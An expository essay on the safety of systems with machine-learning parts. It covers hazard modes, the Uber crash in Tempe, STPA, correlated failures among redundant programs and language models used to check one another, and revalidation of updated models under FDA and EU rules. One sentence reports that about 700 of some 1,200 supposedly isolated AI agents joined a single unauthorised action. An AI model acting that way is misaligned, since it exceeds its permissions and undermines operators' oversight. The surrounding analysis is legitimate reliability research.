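Some hazards arise even when a learned component gives the right answer. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and NASA's Ames Research Center, sort the ways in which a component's output can contribute to a hazard. They ask whether the output is accurate and whether developers would have expected it from their testing:

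| | Accurate output | Output with error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A car correctly measures its distance from a lane line, but the line is an old one that roadworkers have removed | Sensor errors make a lane edge seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts out of its lane |
| Unexpected | A drone turns left to avoid an oncoming aircraft, as its training rewarded, but the rules of the air require both to turn right | A car fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

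An error rate leaves out both accurate cases. Smith and colleagues think developers can mostly prevent the expected modes through better training data and objectives, but need to rely more on runtime monitors and fallbacks for the unexpected ones. They intend the categories for use alongside FMEA.

Whether the lane-keeping network is accurate depends on how its task is defined. It is accurate if it is supposed to find painted lines, but wrong if it is supposed to find the current lane. With a better definition of the task, testers could count some of these hazards as ordinary errors. The categories also cover only part of Leveson's concern, because Smith and colleagues leave interactions between components out of scope.

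### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system had reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have contributed.

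The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour (71 km/h) when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
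| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away, and braking at about 3 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time.

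By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could avoid the pedestrian only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, which Uber's designers had defined as an emergency. In an emergency, the software held back from braking for one second while it checked for a false alarm or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator at the start of that second, during which the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres. By the end of the second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the designers had ruled out hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The software therefore sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

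Volvo had equipped the car with its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

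The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, which it traced to the company's safety culture.

### What a failure rate would have captured

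Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company's records from September 2016 onwards show no earlier collision with a pedestrian. By the zero-failure rule, that would support a claim of fewer than one such collision in about 17,000 trips. The claim may have been true, but it would have revealed none of the weaknesses that led to the crash. Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one, so trips with two operators were evidence about a different system.

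The danger came from wrong labels combined with software that discarded an object's history each time its label changed. A test of the classifier would have counted only the wrong labels. If the software had kept the history, the same number of wrong labels might have done no harm.

The delay in braking would not have appeared in any failure rate, because it worked as designed. Uber had added it because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. It needed to weigh that risk against the chance that the operator would be looking away in a real emergency.

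Conventional methods could have captured the other two weaknesses. In a fault tree of the car as Uber drove it, the analyst would have given the disabled Volvo braking system a failure probability of 1. Uber could also have measured the operator's inattention from the camera inside the car, but the NTSB found that the company rarely used its means of checking on operators. An engineer who knew that she looked down a third of the time would probably not have relied on her to react within one second without an alert.

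An STPA team would have started from the unsafe control action "the car does not brake for a person in its path" and asked how the software, the factory brakes and the operator could each contribute. That brings all four weaknesses into one analysis. This looks easy in hindsight, but a team working in 2017 might not have thought of the changing labels.

Uber's repairs fit Leveson's account because they changed how working parts behaved together. The revised software kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber also removed the delay, permitted hard braking to make a crash less severe, and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

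### Requirements without a number

STPA produces a list of requirements but no estimate of how much risk remains after the developers have met them. A regulator deciding whether to accept a system will want that estimate, and a hospital that can afford only one of two fixes will want to compare the risk remaining after each.

Leveson and Thomas doubt that such a figure would mean much. A probability of failure requires events that follow a statistical pattern, and in their view the behavior of software and people does not follow one. They designed STPA as a worst-case method that identifies what developers should prevent without estimating how likely it is. Since every result traces back to a loss, a team can set priorities by ranking the losses. They also point to an aircraft battery that its manufacturer expected to vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of these batteries malfunctioned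 within two weeks.

The claim about statistics is too strong, since software in use also fails with some frequency. Ranking by loss also gives a fatal scenario that arises every week the same priority as one that arises once a century. And counting events showed that the battery estimate was wrong. Assuming the fleet flew 7,000 hours in those two weeks, the chance of two or more such events would have been about 1 in 4 million if the estimate had been right.

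A better reply is that engineers can use STPA to work out which numbers to measure. Suppose nurses at the hospital give 150 mealtime doses a day, the meal record is wrong for 2% of them, and the nurses catch 90% of those errors. About two patients a week then get insulin for a meal they are not eating. The hospital could measure both percentages, but it would have no reason to until somebody thought of the scenario, and testing the model's accuracy would not reveal it.

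Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They developed the method themselves, and finding more scenarios does not prove that fewer accidents will follow.

### The York researchers' supplements

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues at the University of York argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) that established safety principles, such as the search for single points of failure, still apply to autonomous systems. They say these principles need additions where machines take over perception and decisions from people.

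They describe an autonomous system as a loop that senses, understands, decides and acts. In one analysis, they look for errors in the system's picture of the world that could lead to a hazardous decision. This would apply to the changing labels in Tempe. In another, they look for decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect, such as the one-second delay, which caused harm after the software had recognised that a collision was imminent.

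Both analyses support an eight-phase process for the system as a whole. It starts with the place of use, because the same robot presents different hazards in a factory and in a retirement home. One later phase can include a conventional FMEA, extended to cover failures such as misclassified objects. Another deals with cases where the system has left its intended conditions and handing control to a person is impractical or unethical. Handover particularly concerns McDermid and colleagues, who think vehicles that share control with a driver may be riskier than more autonomous ones, because people find it hard to supervise a machine and take over from it.

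A companion process, AMLAS, covers the machine learning components and has been used more so far. The York group and the satellite company Craft Prospect applied it to a network that detects wildfires from orbit, and an independent team applied it to emergency braking for pedestrians. These examples show that engineers can apply the process to real components. However, McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not precise about how much evidence a system needs, so the regulator's question remains open.

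## Whether backup layers fail independently

Engineers can multiply the failure rates of an AI component and its backup, such as the float switch, to get the rate at which both fail, but only if the two fail independently. Most proposals for using unreliable AI safely include this multiplication, whether they add a monitor, a vote among several models, or a second reviewer. If the layers tend to fail on the same occasions, the true rate can be ten or a hundred times the product, even though each layer performed as expected in its own test.

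Multiplying the failure rates also saves a great deal of testing. By the zero-failure rule, 300 demands without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 100. A team that tests two components this way runs 600 tests, then multiplies the two rates to claim that both fail together only once in 10,000 demands. Testing the pair directly would take 30,000 demands, so the team is assuming independence instead of running more than 29,000 further tests.

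### Shared failures in hardware

Two identical pumps can stop together because both received the same dirty fuel, or because one technician fitted both of them wrongly. Engineers often allow for this with a beta factor, β, which is the share of each part's failures that have a common cause and disable both parts. If each part fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each of two identical parts fails once in 100 demands and 10% of those failures are shared. Shared failures add 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the pair's failure probability, and independent failures that coincide add 0.009², or 0.000081. The pair therefore fails about once in 900 demands, instead of once in 10,000 if all failures were independent, dropping it from SIL 3 to SIL 2. A third identical part hardly helps, because the shared failures disable it too. Reducing the shared fraction, β, to 1% helps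 much more, cutting the pair's failure rate to about one in 5,000.

Engineers can reduce β for physical faults by keeping the parts apart. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider it reasonable to assume that parts fail independently if they have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation, and enough shielding from their surroundings. These measures don't help against a design fault, because two copies of a program fail on the same input however far apart their computers are.

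In the 1970s, software researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Its advocates hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to check simulated radar points against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight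 and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. Instead, this happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed in 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed in all of them. If those two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

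The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the task required. Others tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle, and forgot that the angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the shared mistakes.

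The experiment covered one short program, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience outside their degree programs. Knight and Leveson concluded only that a voting system may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that voting is useless.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

A mathematical explanation came from two researchers at NASA, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. If we pick two programmers at random, both of their programs fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs in the operational profile gives

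P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the squared mean, which is the product of the two versions' failure rates. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is positive unless every input is equally difficult. In this model, two versions therefore fail together at a higher rate than that product whenever difficulty varies, even if their programmers didn't copy from each other or read the same textbook.

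Suppose two versions of a component each have a 20% chance of failing on the same 5% of inputs and never fail on the rest. Each version fails on 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of all inputs. If the two fail independently on each of the hard inputs, both fail on 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.2% of all inputs, which is 20 times the 0.01% given by multiplying their overall failure rates. The rate is higher because the first version fails only on hard inputs, where the second version's chance of failing is 20% rather than 1%.

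In each row of the following table a single version fails 1% of the time, but the failures are more concentrated further down:

| Share of inputs that cause failures | Chance of failure on those inputs | Both of two versions fail | At least two of three versions fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.52% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 1% |

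In the last row, the extra versions add no protection, but you can't tell that from the individual failure rates. Voting can even increase failures. If 60% of programmers write versions that fail on the same 2% of inputs, a single version fails 1.2% of the time and a majority vote of three fails 1.3%.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Shared training data should make language models from different companies get the same questions wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from pairs of models on two public leaderboards. When both models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, which had 71 models, and 42% of the time on Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

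Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. A buyer who used them as independent checks on each other would have gained almost nothing.

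Results from other subjects are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

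Some of this agreement may not be error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) includes a question to which four models all answered D, while the official answer was B. If the answer key is wrong, the models agreed on the correct answer. Mistakes in answer keys could also partly explain why accurate models seem to share more errors, since these models make fewer real errors and questions with wrong keys therefore account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

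The most encouraging figures come from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), in which a panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. By the zero-failure rule, the mathematics result supports a unanimous error rate below about 0.6% on similar problems. On one of the science questions, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram, so an operator relying on disagreement as a warning would have received none.

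How much such a result helps depends on the design. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red whenever the programs disagreed. That system is in danger only if both programs make the same mistake at the same time. If a backup instead takes over after the first component has failed, any wrong answer from the backup is dangerous, whether or not it matches the first component's.

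### Votes among AI-written programs

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. One geometry mistake caused most of these failures. The programs needed to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many calculated the circle passing through all three, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle.

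Changing the agent made only a modest difference. Among pairs of programs that both had failures, 65% of pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend voting. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times. However, one program accounted for 10,469 failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting one bad program, which a longer acceptance test would probably have caught. When two programs in a group shared the geometry mistake, they outvoted the correct one.

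*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the theoretical benefit of voting remains in practice. The researchers gave 224 programming problems to 12 models and kept the programs that passed a basic check. A single program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five did so 91% of the time. This was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have produced. The share was only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a backup would be most useful. Using different models reduced the overlap, but using different prompts hardly changed it.

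Mixing models can also reduce accuracy. Groups of programs from a single model were right 94% of the time, compared with 91% for mixed groups, probably because the stronger models supplied more of the programs in the single-model groups. Adding a weaker model for variety may make a system worse, as it did in the vote on Colombian law.

### Using one model to check another

Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others by comparing the others' answers with their own. A grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and the grader gives the same wrong answer to three of those ten. The grader then approves those three mistakes. A grader that was also wrong 10% of the time, but independently of the model and choosing at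 random among three wrong options, would on average approve one mistake in 30.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well AI reviewers found 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from a more capable reviewer rather than a more independent one. A smaller model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song also could not verify the records of the same-model reviews, which weakens the comparison.

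Agents can also fail together through contact with one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated joined a single unauthorised action. Tests that run each agent alone cannot measure this kind of dependence.

### What makes layers more independent

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance:

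P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two methods can fail together less often than the product of their failure rates. Suppose method A fails 20% of the time on one 5% of inputs, method B fails 20% of the time on a different 5%, and neither fails on the rest. Each method fails on 1% of inputs overall, which gives a product of 0.01%, but they never fail together. If half of the hard inputs are the same for both methods, they fail together 0.1% of the time, ten times the product. Engineers should therefore look for a second layer that finds different inputs difficult, even if its own failure rate is no lower.

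At the chemical plant, a float switch is a better backup for a camera network than a second camera network, because the switch isn't affected by glare or a dirty lens. But if both layers close the same valve, a stuck valve disables both. If the plant must use two networks, engineers can train them on separately collected images and give them different sensors.

Checking a language model's output by a different method usually means using something other than another language model. For example, a program that looks up a filter's test record uses information the model may never have had. Running code tests it in a way that reading it does not. A human reviewer also brings different knowledge, but may use less of it after reading the model's answer.

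Simpler measures seem to help little. When Song hid the original conversation and request from the reviewing model, its score, which combines errors found with false alarms, rose from 27.1% to 28.6%, a difference that chance could explain. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the prompt also made little difference. Both results suggest that much of the dependence comes from the model itself.

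Knight and Leveson recommended copying hardware designers' practice of looking for common failure modes and changing the design to remove them. They mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Mounting one of the parts differently might have helped, but adding a fourth identical part would not have.

### The joint failure rate

For the most critical functions, testing cannot show whether backup layers fail independently enough. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each fail once in a million runs and vote once a second. If they fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere between zero and about 1 in 100. To rule out the higher values, testers would have to show that each pair fails together less often than the whole system is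 allowed to fail, which is no easier than testing the whole system.

Many AI components fail often enough that it is practical to measure how often they and their backups fail together. Suppose a model errs on 1% of demands and its checker misses a fifth of those errors. A test of 10,000 independent demands would produce about 20 joint failures, enough for a rough estimate. The test has to use the model's own errors rather than invented ones, because the same inputs may be hard for both the model and its checker.

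Studies of language models have mostly used examination questions, programming contests and planted errors. They show that dependence is common, but an engineer cannot transfer a figure of 60% or 87% to a particular hospital or factory. Engineers need a count of how often a component and its own monitor or checker fail on the same demand under the system's operational profile, and that count is missing. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) said that assessors of conventional software need to measure the actual dependence and that this is hard. Without such a count, a team has little basis for claiming much more reliability from two AI layers than it has demonstrated for the better one.

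## Whether safety evidence survives a change to the model

Every failure rate a team measures, including how often a component and its backup fail together, describes one version of the model. When the developers retrain or replace the model, they have to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. For the tank controller, the impact analysis answered this question by showing which parts of the program the change could not affect.

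### Why retraining has no local effects

Even a very small model shows the difficulty. Suppose a plant fits a straight line to gauge readings of 1, 2 and 3 units, taken at depths of 1, 2 and 3 metres. The line predicts a depth equal to the reading. The engineers then add a fourth measurement, a reading of 4 units at a depth of 5 metres, and refit the line by least squares, the usual method. The new line is

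depth = 1.3 × reading − 0.5

For a reading of 1, the model predicts 0.8 metres instead of 1, although the original measurement there was right and nobody meant to change anything at that end of the scale.

An engineer can work out how a change to a model with two fitted numbers will affect its output at every depth, but if the model has millions, she knows only that the effect could be anywhere. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known form of this problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on a new task loses its ability at an old one. The paper also cites research in which further training of large models quickly eroded their safeguards, even when the people training them meant no harm.

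The cautious response is to treat all old evidence as expired. According to the survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), nobody can presume that evidence for one configuration of a robot is still valid after a material change. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a US Department of Defense paper, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues make any declaration of assurance depend on revalidation at intervals or after particular events. This approach is sound, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that full revalidation is often impractical because it costs too much, takes too long or needs data that the team no longer has.

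Leaving the model unchanged doesn't preserve the evidence either, because the inputs change. A slow decline in performance may go unnoticed. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture gradual degradation, because such degradation is not a reportable event.

### How many tests it takes to notice a worse version

Two versions of a model can be equally accurate but fail on different cases, so comparing their accuracy, which most teams do first, can miss new errors. If both are 95% accurate, they can disagree on up to 10% of cases. In 10,000 cases, each version makes 500 errors. If none of the errors coincide, the versions disagree on 1,000 cases, and the new version gets 500 wrong that the old version got right.

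Safety-related failures are usually rarer than 5%, and then even a large change in the average is hard to see. Suppose the old version fails on a proportion p₁ of cases and the new one on p₂. If the team tests each version on n separate cases, it needs roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z₁ is 1.645, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good, and z₂ is 0.842, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a doubling from 0.2% to 0.4%, the first factor is 2.487², or 6.18. The bracket is 0.001996 + 0.003984 = 0.00598, and the squared difference is 0.000004. The team therefore needs about 9,200 tests per version, and would expect about 18 failures from the old version and 37 from the new one.

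| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Tests needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 900 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 9,200 |
| 0.02% | 0.04% | 93,000 |

A team that ran only 1,000 tests on each version would notice the doubling from 0.2% to 0.4% about one time in five.

Detecting the damage takes far more tests if it is confined to one condition. Suppose low sun makes up 5% of use, and retraining doubles the failure rate there from 1% to 2%. The overall rate rises only from 0.2% to 0.25%, and detecting that takes about 111,000 test images per version. If the team suspected low sun, it could test that condition alone with about 1,800 images per version. Engineers conventionally use impact analysis to decide where to test, and without it the team here needs about 60 times as many images.

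Testing both versions on the same inputs can reduce the number of inputs needed to detect a change in the failure rate. The reduction is larger when the versions fail on mostly the same inputs, because the comparison depends only on inputs where one version fails and the other succeeds. In the best case, the new version repeats every old failure and adds as many new ones, and about 3,400 shared inputs are enough to detect the doubling from 0.2% to 0.4%. In the worst case, retraining has changed the errors so much that the two versions fail on entirely different inputs, and the team still needs about 9,200.

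When two versions of a classifier give the same label to an image, they are both right or both wrong, so that image doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. If they disagree on 1% of 9,200 images, an assessor needs to check only those 92 to measure the difference. This won't reveal errors that both versions make unless the assessor also checks the images on which they agree.

### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

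Developers often have good reason to think the new version is an improvement. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced…*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) examine how much that belief should count when assessing the new version's reliability. They combine the old system's record with the assessor's confidence in the improvement, and make conservative assumptions about everything the assessor has not stated.

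Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new version is at least as good. In the worst case, the two doubts of 1% and 10% don't overlap and add up to 11%, so the assessor can be only 89% sure that the new version fails that rarely. More years of service from the old version would help very little, since even a perfect record could only raise this confidence to 90%.

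Believing that the new version is probably better also puts no limit on how bad it could be if the assessor is wrong. Only tests of the new version can set that limit, and the conservative Bayesian method described earlier shows how many are needed. An assessor who is 90% sure that the new version is better needs to see about 9,500 demands without a failure to be 95% sure that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The zero-failure rule requires 30,000, so the old record reduces the testing by about two thirds. But an assessor who is only 50% sure of the improvement needs about 33,000, so the old record does not reduce the testing at all.

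A comparison on 1,000 cases would hardly justify the 90% figure when failures are this rare, but the developers' success rate with earlier updates might, if somebody had measured it.

The doubts also accumulate. If the team makes five updates without further testing, and is 90% sure each time that the new version is no worse than the one before, its confidence after the fifth could be as low as 49%. This worst case is not the likely one, but it is a reason to compare each new version with a fixed, well-tested version instead of the one before it.

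### The FDA's change control plan

A manufacturer that significantly changes an approved medical device normally has to ask the FDA for authorisation again, which discourages frequent retraining. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes in advance, and the FDA reviews them together with the original device. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can make those changes without a new application.

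The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the arrangement in detail. The current version of this guidance, the FDA's August 2025 edition, keeps the same three parts:

- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change, with the performance the changed device must reach. It also states whether the software will update itself or people will install the change, and whether every device gets the same update.
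- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed beforehand, and release it.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

One of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The plan requires false alarms to fall significantly and sensitivity, the share of unstable patients the software detects, to stay within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users, records the change and releases the model.

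The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so assume an original sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 2 percentage points. If the two versions are equally sensitive, the formula above gives about 2,800 episodes of instability per version for an 80% chance of passing. A margin of 5 points would need only about 450, so a manufacturer with little data has an incentive to ask for a wider margin.

Comparing each update with the original device limits the total loss in sensitivity. If each update only had to come within 2 points of the previous one, five passing updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 80%. If each is compared with the original instead, no update can pass with a sensitivity below 88%.

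### What falls outside a plan

In the same example, the manufacturer finds that a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but it needs a new application because the plan neither includes prediction nor contains a method for testing it. The FDA reaches the same conclusion about skin-lesion software whose plan covers more smartphones with suitable cameras. Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering a version for patients instead of doctors, would require a new application.

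A planned change can also fall outside the protocol. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model as intended but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The maker therefore needs to submit a new application, whatever the test results. Otherwise, a manufacturer could change the reference standard after seeing the data and get almost any model to pass.

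*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* similarly states that a plan under the August 2025 guidance does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, but it suggests that manufacturers limit what those updates may do.

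In effect, the plan replaces an impact analysis of the model's internals with a commitment about its measured behaviour. This is probably the best substitute available for a learned component, but the protocol covers only the properties that somebody thought to measure, and it is subject to all the sample-size problems above.

### One update made under a plan

Fibresolve, made by the American company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares that version with the second, which adds another network and uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

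They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified (of 83) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it correctly identified (of 217) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The versions disagreed on only 10 patients. Since version 2 was right about six more patients than version 1, it must have corrected eight errors and introduced two new ones. That is encouraging, but if each disagreement were equally likely to favor either version, version 2 would still be right in at least eight of the 10 about 5% of the time.

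The plan allowed sensitivity to fall by up to 10 percentage points, so the new version could have passed with a sensitivity not far above 31%. The result was much better, with a 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity that ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1.

The test has two limitations that would matter more for later updates. The scans date from 2005 to 2018, so the test doesn't measure how either version performs on today's patients and scanners. And if IMVARIA keeps testing new versions on the same 300 patients, it will gradually select versions that happen to do well on those patients.

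IMVARIA's design also preserved some of the old evidence. Version 2 needs a measurement of lung capacity. For patients without one (29 of the 300), the software runs version 1, so nobody has to re-establish how the model behaves on their scans. Other developers could do the same wherever they can cleanly separate a class of inputs and keep using the old model for it, though the old evidence still depends on the patients in that class not having changed.

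### Who uses the plans, and the European rule

The plans are optional, as FDA staff explained in a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of those plans, 72% reported all the elements the researchers looked for.

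*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share of devices with plans for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 (16.7%). If both counts were right and used the same list, only 15 of the other 626 devices would have had a plan. More likely, the researchers counted devices differently. Plans are unusual by either count, and neither count shows whether devices with plans are safer.

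Under a similar rule in the European Union's AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a system meets the Act's requirements. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) explains that a change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider can avoid a new assessment for later changes by defining them during the first assessment and documenting them.

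*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies the main weakness of this exception, which is that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A provider might write "retraining every three months on new hospital data, with sensitivity never below 88% on a fixed test", or just "regular retraining to improve performance". The second would clearly fall short of the FDA's guidance, which calls for specific changes linked to specific tests. It is unclear whether it would satisfy the Act, so a vague declaration could exempt almost any update from a new assessment.

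### Updates that users cannot see

An update can satisfy the regulator and still make a system less safe, because users have adapted to the old version. Ferrario and Hatherley call this problem update opacity. It occurs when expert users cannot tell why the new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input.

Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong in 5% of cases, and the doctors who use it have learned its habits and catch 80% of its errors. One case in 100 then goes wrong. A new version is wrong in only 4% of cases, but three quarters of its errors are of an unfamiliar kind, and the doctors catch only 40% of those. The errors that get through now come to

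0.01 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.02

or two cases in 100. The model has improved and the results for patients are twice as bad, at least until the doctors learn its new habits. These figures are invented, but they show why a test of the model alone can't settle whether an update is safe.

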